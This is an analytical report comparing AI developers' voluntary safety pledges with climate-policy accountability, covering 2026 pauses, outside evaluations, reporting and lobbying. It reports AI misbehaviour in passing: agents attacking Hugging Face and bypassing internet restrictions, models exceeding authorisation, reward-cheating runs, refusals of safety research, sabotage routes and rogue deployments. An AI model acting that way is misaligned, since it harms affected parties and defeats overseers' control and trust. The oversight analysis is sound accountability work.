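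A company's conduct while it waits for competitors matters a great deal. Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's old policy, the company started from strong safeguards and might lower them if a competitor did not match them. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. A conditional clause is more credible if the company keeps its safeguards while it waits, publishes its evidence about the competitor and restores any lowered safeguard by a set date. OpenAI's clause partly meets these conditions but sets no date for restoring safeguards.

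### The pauses of 2026

Several months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, the companies began to pause work anyway. OpenAI restricted internal work on GPT-6 Astra in early August. On 18 August it announced that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks. Axios reported this in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, adds that the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

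Anthropic had its own incidents. It disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions. The company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, and coverage up to early October does not appear to report a resumption. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably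 stay within what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

No earlier pledge clearly required most of these stops. The August restriction on Astra comes closest to being required, because OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during the development of Critical models, but the company acted before it had confirmed that Astra was one. The training pauses followed incidents, whereas paragraph IV and the frameworks tie action to thresholds. Neither of Anthropic's two firm promises to delay appears to have applied to its pause, though the pause fits its statement that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

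GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge. If it was at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it was probably also at the Critical level, so both paragraph IV and OpenAI's framework would have forbidden its release without adequate safeguards. OpenAI may therefore have kept a promise when it shelved the model, but the reported facts do not show whether managers did so because of the framework or would have done so anyway.

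The pauses weaken the argument that competition makes stopping impossible, since OpenAI halted important work for two weeks in the summer and still began releasing a leading model on 3 September. But the pauses do not show what a company would do if safety required it to stop for a year, which is the case that most worried Anthropic. They also do not make the Seoul promise much more credible, because a company that stops by choice can restart whenever it likes. With a prior commitment, outsiders would have known what had to change before training resumed and who would check it.

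### Broken pledges and deception law

Consumer-protection law is one way to hold a company to a voluntary pledge. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the policy the FTC has followed since 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

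The agency has often applied this law to broken privacy promises. In 2011 it charged Facebook with telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled by accepting a binding order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order. Its voluntary statement became an enforceable duty only after the first case.

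A pledge about catastrophic risk is a harder case. Privacy promises concern the customer's own data, but few people choose a chatbot because its maker has promised to pause training under certain conditions. Words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate" also make a breach difficult to prove. Anthropic had openly reserved the right to revise its policy, and it announced the change before it applied. The FTC has objected to some rewritten promises, but its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the seller of Hooked on Phonics, is a weak comparison. The FTC charged Gateway with applying a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one, while Anthropic's new policy governs later decisions about its models.

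The law would be more useful against a company that advertised a safety framework while ignoring it. With xAI's missing model card for Grok 4, a regulator could have pointed to a specific statement and a specific omission, but would still have had to show that the statement mattered to customers.

California's SB 53 avoids that problem for large developers by prohibiting them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, a legally binding duty similar to the Seoul clause on change. Anthropic, however, handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its voluntary policy would not automatically breach the framework that California can enforce.

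On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). The confirmed facts do not establish that the FTC is investigating the Seoul commitments or treating any safety framework as a deceptive statement. The agency can also act against unfair practices that involve no broken promise, and it can demand information from companies without accusing them of anything.

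## Public reporting and independent verification

### The climate rule for reporting

When the UN expert group examined net-zero pledges in 2022, outsiders often could not tell whether a company was on track. Many companies published little about their progress or put the information behind paywalls, and those that did publish used different formats. The group's eighth recommendation therefore requires organisations to report every year against a baseline, in a standardised open format, on public platforms that feed the UN's Global Climate Action Portal.

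If a cement maker reports emissions of 80 units, a reader needs the baseline of 100 to know that it has cut them by a fifth, and last year's figure of 76 to know that they are rising again. A common format matters most when total emissions rise, because without one the company could switch to reporting emissions per tonne of cement if that figure had fallen.

The group also wanted a central repository with built-in data quality checks, open to every user and free for companies to upload to. Voluntary initiatives would give their members a reporting template, check that reports were complete, and review complaints from the public.

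According to IISD's summary, the group's principles limit transparency to "non-competitive" data, which leaves some room for commercial secrets. AI companies need more room than that, because a precise account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon could help someone else do the same. An annual emissions total reveals few trade secrets and cannot help anyone pollute.

### The exemptions in paragraphs VII and VIII

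Paragraph VII of the Seoul text, on public transparency, sets no frequency, baseline, format or platform for reporting. A company could publish one web page in 2025, never update it, and argue that it had complied.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* called the transparency commitment limited because it exempts risky or commercially sensitive information. The exemption in the UK government text is ambiguous because it ends with the words "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". If this phrase applies to both grounds, a company has to weigh even a safety risk against the public's interest in knowing. If it applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk, however small, justifies withholding information. Under either reading, the company makes the judgment itself and does not have to disclose that it has withheld anything.

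Sharing the withheld details with home governments is a sensible safeguard, since a government can often receive information that would be dangerous to publish. But the public cannot know whether a company has shared them.

Under Paragraph VIII, companies agree to explain how, if at all, outsiders help check that they follow their own frameworks. This is the closest the commitments come to what climate policy calls verification.

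Under the tests used for the other criteria, the Seoul text partly meets the UN rule on reporting. Independent verification counts as absent, because a company can keep every commitment without it. These judgements are based on the wording, and several signatories do much more than it requires.

### What system cards and risk reports supply

Developers mostly report on safety in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the model's tests and limits. A risk report uses such evidence to support a conclusion about how dangerous the company's models are. For example, Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 examined eight routes by which the model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. For each route, it listed the factors that reduce the risk and estimated how strong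 they were.

Anthropic's next general risk report, from August 2026, covers current capabilities, behaviour and safeguards for each type of risk, then looks ahead and makes recommendations for the industry. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report's information stops at 15 July. He thinks a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but is now quite long.

These documents are published more often than annual emissions reports and give more detailed reasoning, but they are much harder to compare because each company picks its own tests, thresholds and level of detail. Even one tester can have trouble comparing two models from the same company. While measuring how long a task Anthropic's models could complete, METR found 5 runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did. These counts do not establish that the newer model cheats almost four times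 as often, because METR used different infrastructure for the two models and did not search for cheating in an identical way, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

A common format could start with quantities that are easier to define. In the same review, METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. If Anthropic published this figure every year, readers could see whether coverage had changed. Other developers could report the share of their internal AI use that they monitor. These figures would measure effort rather than risk and would not show how well a company monitors, but many activity targets in climate plans have the same limitations.

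### The study of the White House commitments

An earlier set of pledges shows how little outsiders can learn when reporting is left to the companies. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Ten of the sixteen later signed the Seoul commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company and indicator, they searched for documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

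OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The ten companies that also signed at Seoul averaged 63%. Scores varied even more between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and other ways to show where content came from | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
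| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The last figure appears as 17% in the study's abstract, and Palantir seems to explain the discrepancy. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points for weight security, but the detailed scores give it all three points. The average is 16.7% if Palantir scores zero and 22.9% if it scores 100%.

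In this study, researchers gave a company zero on an indicator if they found no evidence that it had done what it promised, so a company that acted without disclosing it scored the same as one that did nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security could therefore score zero on weight security because it hadn't published details, and it might have good reason not to, since a detailed description of its defences could help a thief.

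The method can also give too much credit. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, but many of them had nothing to watermark because they make no audio or visual models. Such a company could get four of the 30 points, as many as Apple earned in total, without doing anything. Among the eight companies that do make these models, the average was 84%, still the highest for any commitment.

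Counting silence as failure is a reasonable way to measure credibility, because outsiders have no reason to believe a promise that leaves no public trace, but it is a poor way to measure conduct. The need for secrecy also explains less of this silence than it seems to. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the indicators on weight security, so others could probably publish more without helping anyone steal their weights.

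All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which they have a commercial reason to advertise, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations that earned the point. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. This is a bad sign for the backstop in paragraph VII, although companies may have shared some information secretly.

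The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 76%. Since about half of the final scores were positive, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as one to "protect children". They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and suggest a transparency report six months after signing. They praise an Anthropic web page that lists what the company has done about each of its voluntary commitments. Any signatory could publish such a page for the eight paragraphs of the Seoul commitments.

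### Validation, verification and the choice of checker

The reliability of a public report depends on the company's honesty and care, so climate policy adds outside checks. ISO's draft standard calls for validation of assumptions about the future and verification of reported results.

In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic argued that sabotage risk would also be low for similar models in the near future if certain assumptions held. METR mostly agreed in its review, but thought Anthropic had left out the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. This was validation because it concerned Anthropic's assumptions about models it had not yet built.

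METR checked a staff survey whose result was the main basis for Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold in its policy. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared this with the system card and saw that five of them had first answered that it was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR warned that the follow-up might have pressured them and that the wording somewhat overstated the result.

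Either kind of check can come from three kinds of checker:

- A first party is the organisation itself. Anthropic's own stress-testing team reviewed the sabotage report before METR did.
- A second party has a stake in the organisation's work, as a customer does. A bank that tests a model's safeguards before buying access to it would be one.
- A third party is external and independent. METR and the UK AI Security Institute are the usual examples in AI.

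The climate texts disagree about how independent the checker must be. The UN expert group insists that independent third parties verify reported emission cuts, and wants large businesses to seek independent evaluation of their targets, internal controls and climate governance. Draft ISO 14060 lets the organisation choose the checker, so a company could in principle check itself and still make a claim under the standard.

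ISO's rules do not allow its standards to prescribe who does the checking, so the lack of a third-party requirement does not mean that ISO's experts thought self-checking was just as good. ISO acknowledges in its guidance that people are more likely to believe a claim if an accredited third party has checked it. Governments can adopt the standard and add a third-party requirement. Nobody will add one to a voluntary pledge, so the UN rule is the better test for judging such pledges.

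National accreditation bodies also assess whether climate verifiers are competent and impartial, so a company cannot simply hire the most lenient one. AI evaluation mostly lacks this accreditation, which leaves developers free to choose a lenient evaluator.

### How METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report

METR's review of the sabotage report is one of the best-documented outside checks in AI because METR published an account of the review's terms as well as its findings.

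Anthropic decided to invite a review and agreed to METR as the reviewer. This is normal in voluntary arrangements, but it gives any evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it reviews.

METR received the report on 11 February 2026, including five passages that Anthropic planned to remove from the public version, along with a draft of the internal stress-testing review. METR asked more than two dozen questions, some of which led to several rounds of messages. One answer revealed that an automated scan of Anthropic's training environments for dangerous incentives had failed to run on 4% of them, which a reader of the public report alone could not have known to ask about. Anthropic had done a basic human check of those the scan missed, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty.

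METR also judged the five removals, four of which were labelled as intellectual property and one as public safety. It asked whether they were limited in scope, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether they fairly balanced Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR accepted all five on balance, though it found two of the labels slightly inaccurate and thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage. This kind of review is a practical way to police the exemption in paragraph VII, because an outsider who has seen the hidden text can tell readers whether the company had a good reason to hide it.

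METR had much less freedom over its own publication. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review. Anthropic could also veto the review altogether. In the end, METR rephrased one minor point. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if nothing appeared. Still, METR wrote that it wanted future companies to be able to redact its reviews but not veto them.

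METR sent a draft of its review on 25 February. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found significant weaknesses in the reasoning. In particular, it doubted that the tests would have detected hidden misbehaviour and thought the staff survey was weak evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic revised its report by 3 March, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. It published both versions of the review, so readers can see what changed.

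METR did the same in May when it reviewed another Anthropic report, on whether AI could dangerously automate research. METR (2026) advised readers to use the original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This is good practice because readers who see only a reviewer's final opinion can't tell a company that fixed ten serious errors from one that made none.

Nothing obliged Anthropic to make these revisions, and Opus 4.6 was already on the market, so a worse finding could not have prevented its release. METR counted the weeks of public use without a major incident as evidence and wrote that it would have been less confident without them. Under draft ISO 14060, by contrast, a company may not make its claim until somebody has validated and verified it. An equivalent rule for AI would require the review before release, at least for models close to a threshold.

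### Four companies and a government tester

METR negotiated better terms for its next project. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their unedited written reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very robust.

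The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each approved which non-public information about itself could appear in it. Before approving that information, a company could leave the project for any reason without METR announcing it. This creates a selection problem because, if five companies take part and the one with the worst safeguards leaves, readers see four companies and no sign of the fifth. The four named companies stayed, so this is mainly a risk for future assessments that use the same terms.

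METR openly acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the project and how hard it contested redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful reviewer should leave out weak claims anyway. But avoiding comparisons works against the UN rule that the public should be able to see which companies are doing better.

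Confidentiality rules can also prevent an evaluator from warning anyone informally. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy and tells staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. Companies would be unlikely to share secrets without such rules, but the rules mean that an evaluator needs a way to report alarming discoveries that has been agreed in advance.

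The UK AI Security Institute is less dependent on the companies because the British government runs and funds it. A government body may also be able to handle information that a company would not give to a non-profit. But the institute still relies on companies for access, as it did for the unfiltered version of GPT-6 Astra. Its findings on that model became public only after the release had begun.

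The institute's work on earlier Claude models shows how much can stay hidden even when several outsiders are involved. The institute had found that those models often refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic then reported a significant improvement in Opus 4.6. METR asked what had caused the improvement and withdrew its objection after Anthropic explained it privately. That explanation is not public.

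### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it will let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic began with METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally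 privileged material or the models' architecture.

Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover. These terms are much better than those of the review seven months earlier. They followed a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

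Other evaluators have less freedom. The arrangements described so far compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's sabotage review, early 2026 | Full report and answers to questions | Anthropic could redact or veto |
| METR's four-company assessment, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Companies approved disclosures about themselves and could leave silently |
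| Anthropic's first tier | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic's second tier | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object |
| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of that report, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Until then, if a first-tier evaluator publishes no criticism, readers cannot tell whether it had any.

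The choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, is more questionable. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

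Payment alone need not disqualify a checker, since companies commonly pay for their own financial audits and climate verification. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees. The joint business is the bigger problem, because it gives Accenture a commercial interest in Claude's success and therefore in a reassuring result. In ISO's terms, Accenture looks more like a second party than a third. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, which would avoid this conflict.

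Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a company that sells security services, replies that large banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

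Evaluators who can read a random 10% of a company's internal incident records have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of seeing a problem that appears in 50 records, but only a 10% chance of seeing one that appears in a single record. A small team can therefore find recurring problems fairly reliably, but it needs luck, tips from staff or good search tools to find a rare event. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic is encouraging employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. This may help more than reading additional documents at random.

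OpenAI took longer and has so far offered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not provide the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, made at the White House, and did not mention Altman's. Mowshowitz hopes the first phase will lead to the fuller access. As of late November, Anthropic had kept its pledge with one evaluator, and OpenAI had only partly kept its own.

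### The White House accord and the audit laws

The promise OpenAI cited was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee at each company.

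The accord goes further than paragraph VIII, since a company can no longer comply by answering that no outsider is involved. But it is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. The word "evaluators" also allows very different kinds of check. An auditor normally tests a company against a fixed standard and gives an opinion on whether it complies, while an evaluator may investigate only one model or one type of risk. A company could therefore fulfil the accord with a narrow evaluation, without anyone checking whether it follows its own safety framework. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of Altman's pledge, which suggests that the accord demands much less than the pledge.

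Two states have addressed audits directly. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, so the first are more than a year away. California's measure is a registry of auditors, which could serve some of the purpose of accreditation in climate policy if the state admits only competent and impartial firms. Each state has part of what the other needs, because a registry does not by itself make companies hire an auditor, and an audit requirement is worth little if companies can hire whomever they like.

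An annual audit matches the UN group's reporting schedule but may be too slow for AI. OpenAI's first High and first Critical models in cybersecurity were only seven months apart, so a model could cross a threshold and be released between audits. An annual auditor could still check afterward whether the company had followed its framework, but an independent reviewer would have to be involved before the release to affect the decision.

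## Lobbying and support for binding rules

Companies use lobbying, trade associations and political donations to influence laws such as the audit rules in Illinois and California. A company could keep every public promise and still fund efforts to stop those promises from becoming law. The climate rules therefore also cover companies' political activity.

### The climate rule for lobbying

The UN High-Level Expert Group's sixth recommendation, on lobbying, also covers trade associations, because an association can fight a carbon tax for a whole industry while each member tells its customers that it supports net zero. Under the rule, companies should publish a list of the associations they belong to, encourage them to support climate action, and have a plan for increasing the pressure if an association refuses, including the option of leaving.

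The group also wants each company to name the policies it would need to cut its emissions in line with 1.5 °C, and to say how far its emissions would fall if governments adopted them. A steelmaker might write that a carbon price of $100 a tonne would let it close its last coal furnace by 2035. The steelmaker would then find it awkward to lobby against that price, and a government would know what it could gain by introducing the price.

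ISO recommends in its guidelines that an organisation's leaders align its actions with its policies, "including public policy and advocacy". It also says that leaders should be directly accountable for the advocacy of climate legislation, among other things.

The Seoul commitments contain nothing on lobbying. The closest provisions are paragraph V, under which companies contribute to best practice and international standards, and paragraph II, under which their thresholds should align with international agreements their home governments have joined. A company could satisfy both while lobbying its home government against joining such agreements.

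### How InfluenceMap scores climate lobbying

Outsiders can measure lobbying well enough to compare companies. The think tank InfluenceMap has done so for climate policy since 2015 and, according to its *LobbyMap Data*, covers 1,000 companies and 330 industry associations. Its method, described in *LobbyMap Methodology*, uses only public evidence, such as responses to government consultations, statements by chief executives, calls with investors, and documents obtained through freedom of information requests.

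Each piece of evidence gets a score on a five-point scale. For a specific government proposal, the scale works like this:

- +2 for strong support, or for advocacy that would make the policy stronger
- +1 for general support
- 0 for an unclear position
- −1 for a lack of support, or for support with major conditions that would weaken the policy
- −2 for opposition

InfluenceMap judges a company's position on a policy against an external benchmark. The benchmark is the government's proposal if the government is a party to the Paris Agreement, the proposal is consistent with IPCC findings, and lobbying has not already changed it significantly. Otherwise, the benchmark is the IPCC findings. Without the condition about earlier lobbying, a company could help gut a bill and then earn a good score for endorsing what was left.

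InfluenceMap then takes a weighted average of the scores. Consultation responses and statements by senior managers count most, and positions on specific policies count more than general ones. Suppose a company publishes eight general statements in favour of climate action, each scored +1, and sends regulators two letters opposing new rules, each scored −2. If all ten items count equally, the average is +0.4, or 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. If each letter counts three times as much as a statement, the average falls to about −0.29, or 43. InfluenceMap's actual weights are more complicated. On its scale, a score of 60 indicates mixed engagement, and scores below 50 indicate a growing conflict with climate goals.

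A second score covers trade associations. InfluenceMap assesses each association as it would a company, then estimates the association's power and the strength of the company's ties to it. The tie is stronger if the company sits on the association's board, and weaker if the company has clearly and publicly disagreed with the association. A third measure shows how actively a company lobbies, whichever side it takes.

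InfluenceMap acknowledges that its method misses private meetings and does not show whether a company's lobbying changed a particular decision. Missing evidence has no effect on a company's score, because InfluenceMap redistributes the weight to the evidence it has. Wang and colleagues instead scored silence as zero in their study of the White House commitments. InfluenceMap's choice is reasonable for lobbying, since a company that says nothing about a bill may have no position on it, but it also favours companies that lobby in private.

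### A yardstick for AI lobbying

An AI version could use the same kinds of evidence, five-point scale and treatment of trade associations, but choosing a benchmark would be much harder. A company that opposes an AI bill can say that it supports safety but expects this bill to drive research abroad or lock in bad tests, and there is no equivalent of the IPCC's pathways to check that claim against. Government proposals are also a weaker benchmark for AI than they are for climate policy, because governments have no shared goal like the one in the Paris Agreement, and a state may want rules that its national government opposes.

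The Future of Life Institute has tried to judge AI lobbying without such a benchmark. One of the 37 indicators in its July 2026 index covers companies' engagement with safety regulation. The index concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation, and it advised Google DeepMind and OpenAI to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. This is the informed opinion of an expert panel, and another panel might judge the same evidence differently.

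Broader accusations are even harder to assess. Carrier Management (2025) quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that US AI companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards". An assessor cannot score such a claim without knowing which company, bill and provision it refers to.

An assessor can avoid most of the difficulty by asking only whether the company opposes a legal duty to do what it has already pledged to do. The assessor would take each duty in a bill, look for a matching promise in the Seoul text or the company's safety framework, and score the company's position only on the duties that match.

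A company can oppose such a duty without being hypocritical. Someone can give a tenth of their income to charity and oppose a law that would make everybody do the same. A company may likewise think that a bill's penalties are too harsh, that its wording is too vague to follow, or that the wrong regulator would enforce it. But AI companies say that they cannot keep costly promises while their competitors ignore such promises. A law that applies to all of them removes that obstacle, so a company that makes this argument needs a better reason to oppose the law than the charitable giver does.

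The test favors companies with vague pledges, because they have few promises to contradict. A company could also improve its result by deleting a promise before a bill on the subject came up. An assessor should therefore use both the company's current pledges and those in force when it signed at Seoul, and report how many of a bill's duties matched a pledge.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on two California bills

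SB 1047 is a good first case because California's legislature passed it in August 2024, soon after Seoul. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write, publish and follow a safety protocol, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. These duties closely match the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework and paragraph IV's promise to stop. The bill would also have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, neither of which is in the Seoul text.

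OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, three months after signing the Seoul commitments. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and push talent out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill, and that the bill asked large developers to do what they had already committed to do.

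OpenAI fails the narrow test on SB 1047 because it opposed a bill whose central duties it had just accepted voluntarily. Its objection was mainly about which government should legislate, so its opposition does not show that it rejected those duties everywhere.

Anthropic's position was more mixed. In July 2024, it offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe instead of enforcing detailed standards beforehand, and argued that safety practices were too new to fix in law. After the legislature made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

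On InfluenceMap's scale, the first letter would probably score −1 and the second +1. But the second letter concerned a bill that Anthropic had helped to weaken, and InfluenceMap's rule about earlier lobbying is meant for such cases. Against the original bill, Anthropic partly passes, because it accepted the duties but opposed enforcing them before any harm had occurred.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

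California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not forbid them to release a dangerous model. Anthropic clearly passes the test on this bill, which it endorsed three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would prefer federal rules, but that AI would advance faster than Washington could agree on them. It also said that without a legal duty, developers might cut back their safety disclosures to compete.

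In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom that did not name SB 53, OpenAI proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. The EU code contains duties similar to those in SB 53, so the proposal is not opposition to the duties themselves. A federal agreement might be much weaker, however, so an assessor could reasonably score the letter at 0 or −1.

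Both companies responded more favorably to SB 53 than to its predecessor. This may be because SB 53 was a better bill, but it also left out the duty closest to paragraph IV. These verdicts are based on public letters, and records of private meetings could change them in either direction.

### Political donations

Companies and their executives have also tried to influence who writes the laws. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a group of political committees launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in funding commitments. The group says it wants one national framework for AI instead of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had co-sponsored the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety.

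Meta has set up its own political committees to support candidates in state elections who favour the AI industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards. The company explained that large sums had already gone to opposing groups.

OpenAI expressed support for the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it in December 2025, while calling for federal legislation, but its president, Brockman, was funding a campaign against one of the law's authors. Because he was spending his own money, it would be unfair to score the donations as a company decision. InfluenceMap treats a senior executive's role in a trade association as evidence of a strong tie between the association and the company. An AI index could treat an executive's donations to a political committee the same way, and count the tie as weaker if the company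 publicly disagrees with the committee.

Election spending is also harder to compare with a pledge than a letter is. A committee may run advertisements about immigration or taxes that do not mention AI, so the list of candidates it supports and opposes is often the best evidence of its purpose. InfluenceMap's definition of lobbying includes campaign funding, but its main sources do not include donation records. An AI version of its method would need those records because so much money is now involved.

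### From voluntary pledges to law

If companies lobbied in line with their pledges, the pledges should eventually become law, as the UN High-Level Expert Group wanted in its tenth recommendation. The group wanted regulation to cover state-owned and privately held companies too. By 2022, jurisdictions phasing in at least some mandatory sustainability reporting accounted for nearly half of world GDP.

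Higham (2022), writing for the London School of Economics, considers the explicit call for regulation one of the report's most significant innovations. He also notes that the group does not fully explain how to work out an organisation's fair share of emission cuts. A regulator would have to decide this before setting a binding target. Legislators working on AI have a similar problem with thresholds, and so far the American states have mostly let each company choose its own.

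The table compares the Seoul paragraphs with three sets of rules, and its entries are interpretations of those rules. In the EU, the AI Act has imposed duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers can comply by following a detailed code of practice or by other means. Meta declined to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but the Act still applies to Meta. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so smaller signatories are exempt from them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and its final version largely follows California's law.

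| Seoul paragraph | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: assess risks | Duty | Duty | Duty |
| II: set thresholds | Through the code | Duty, but the company chooses the level | As in California |
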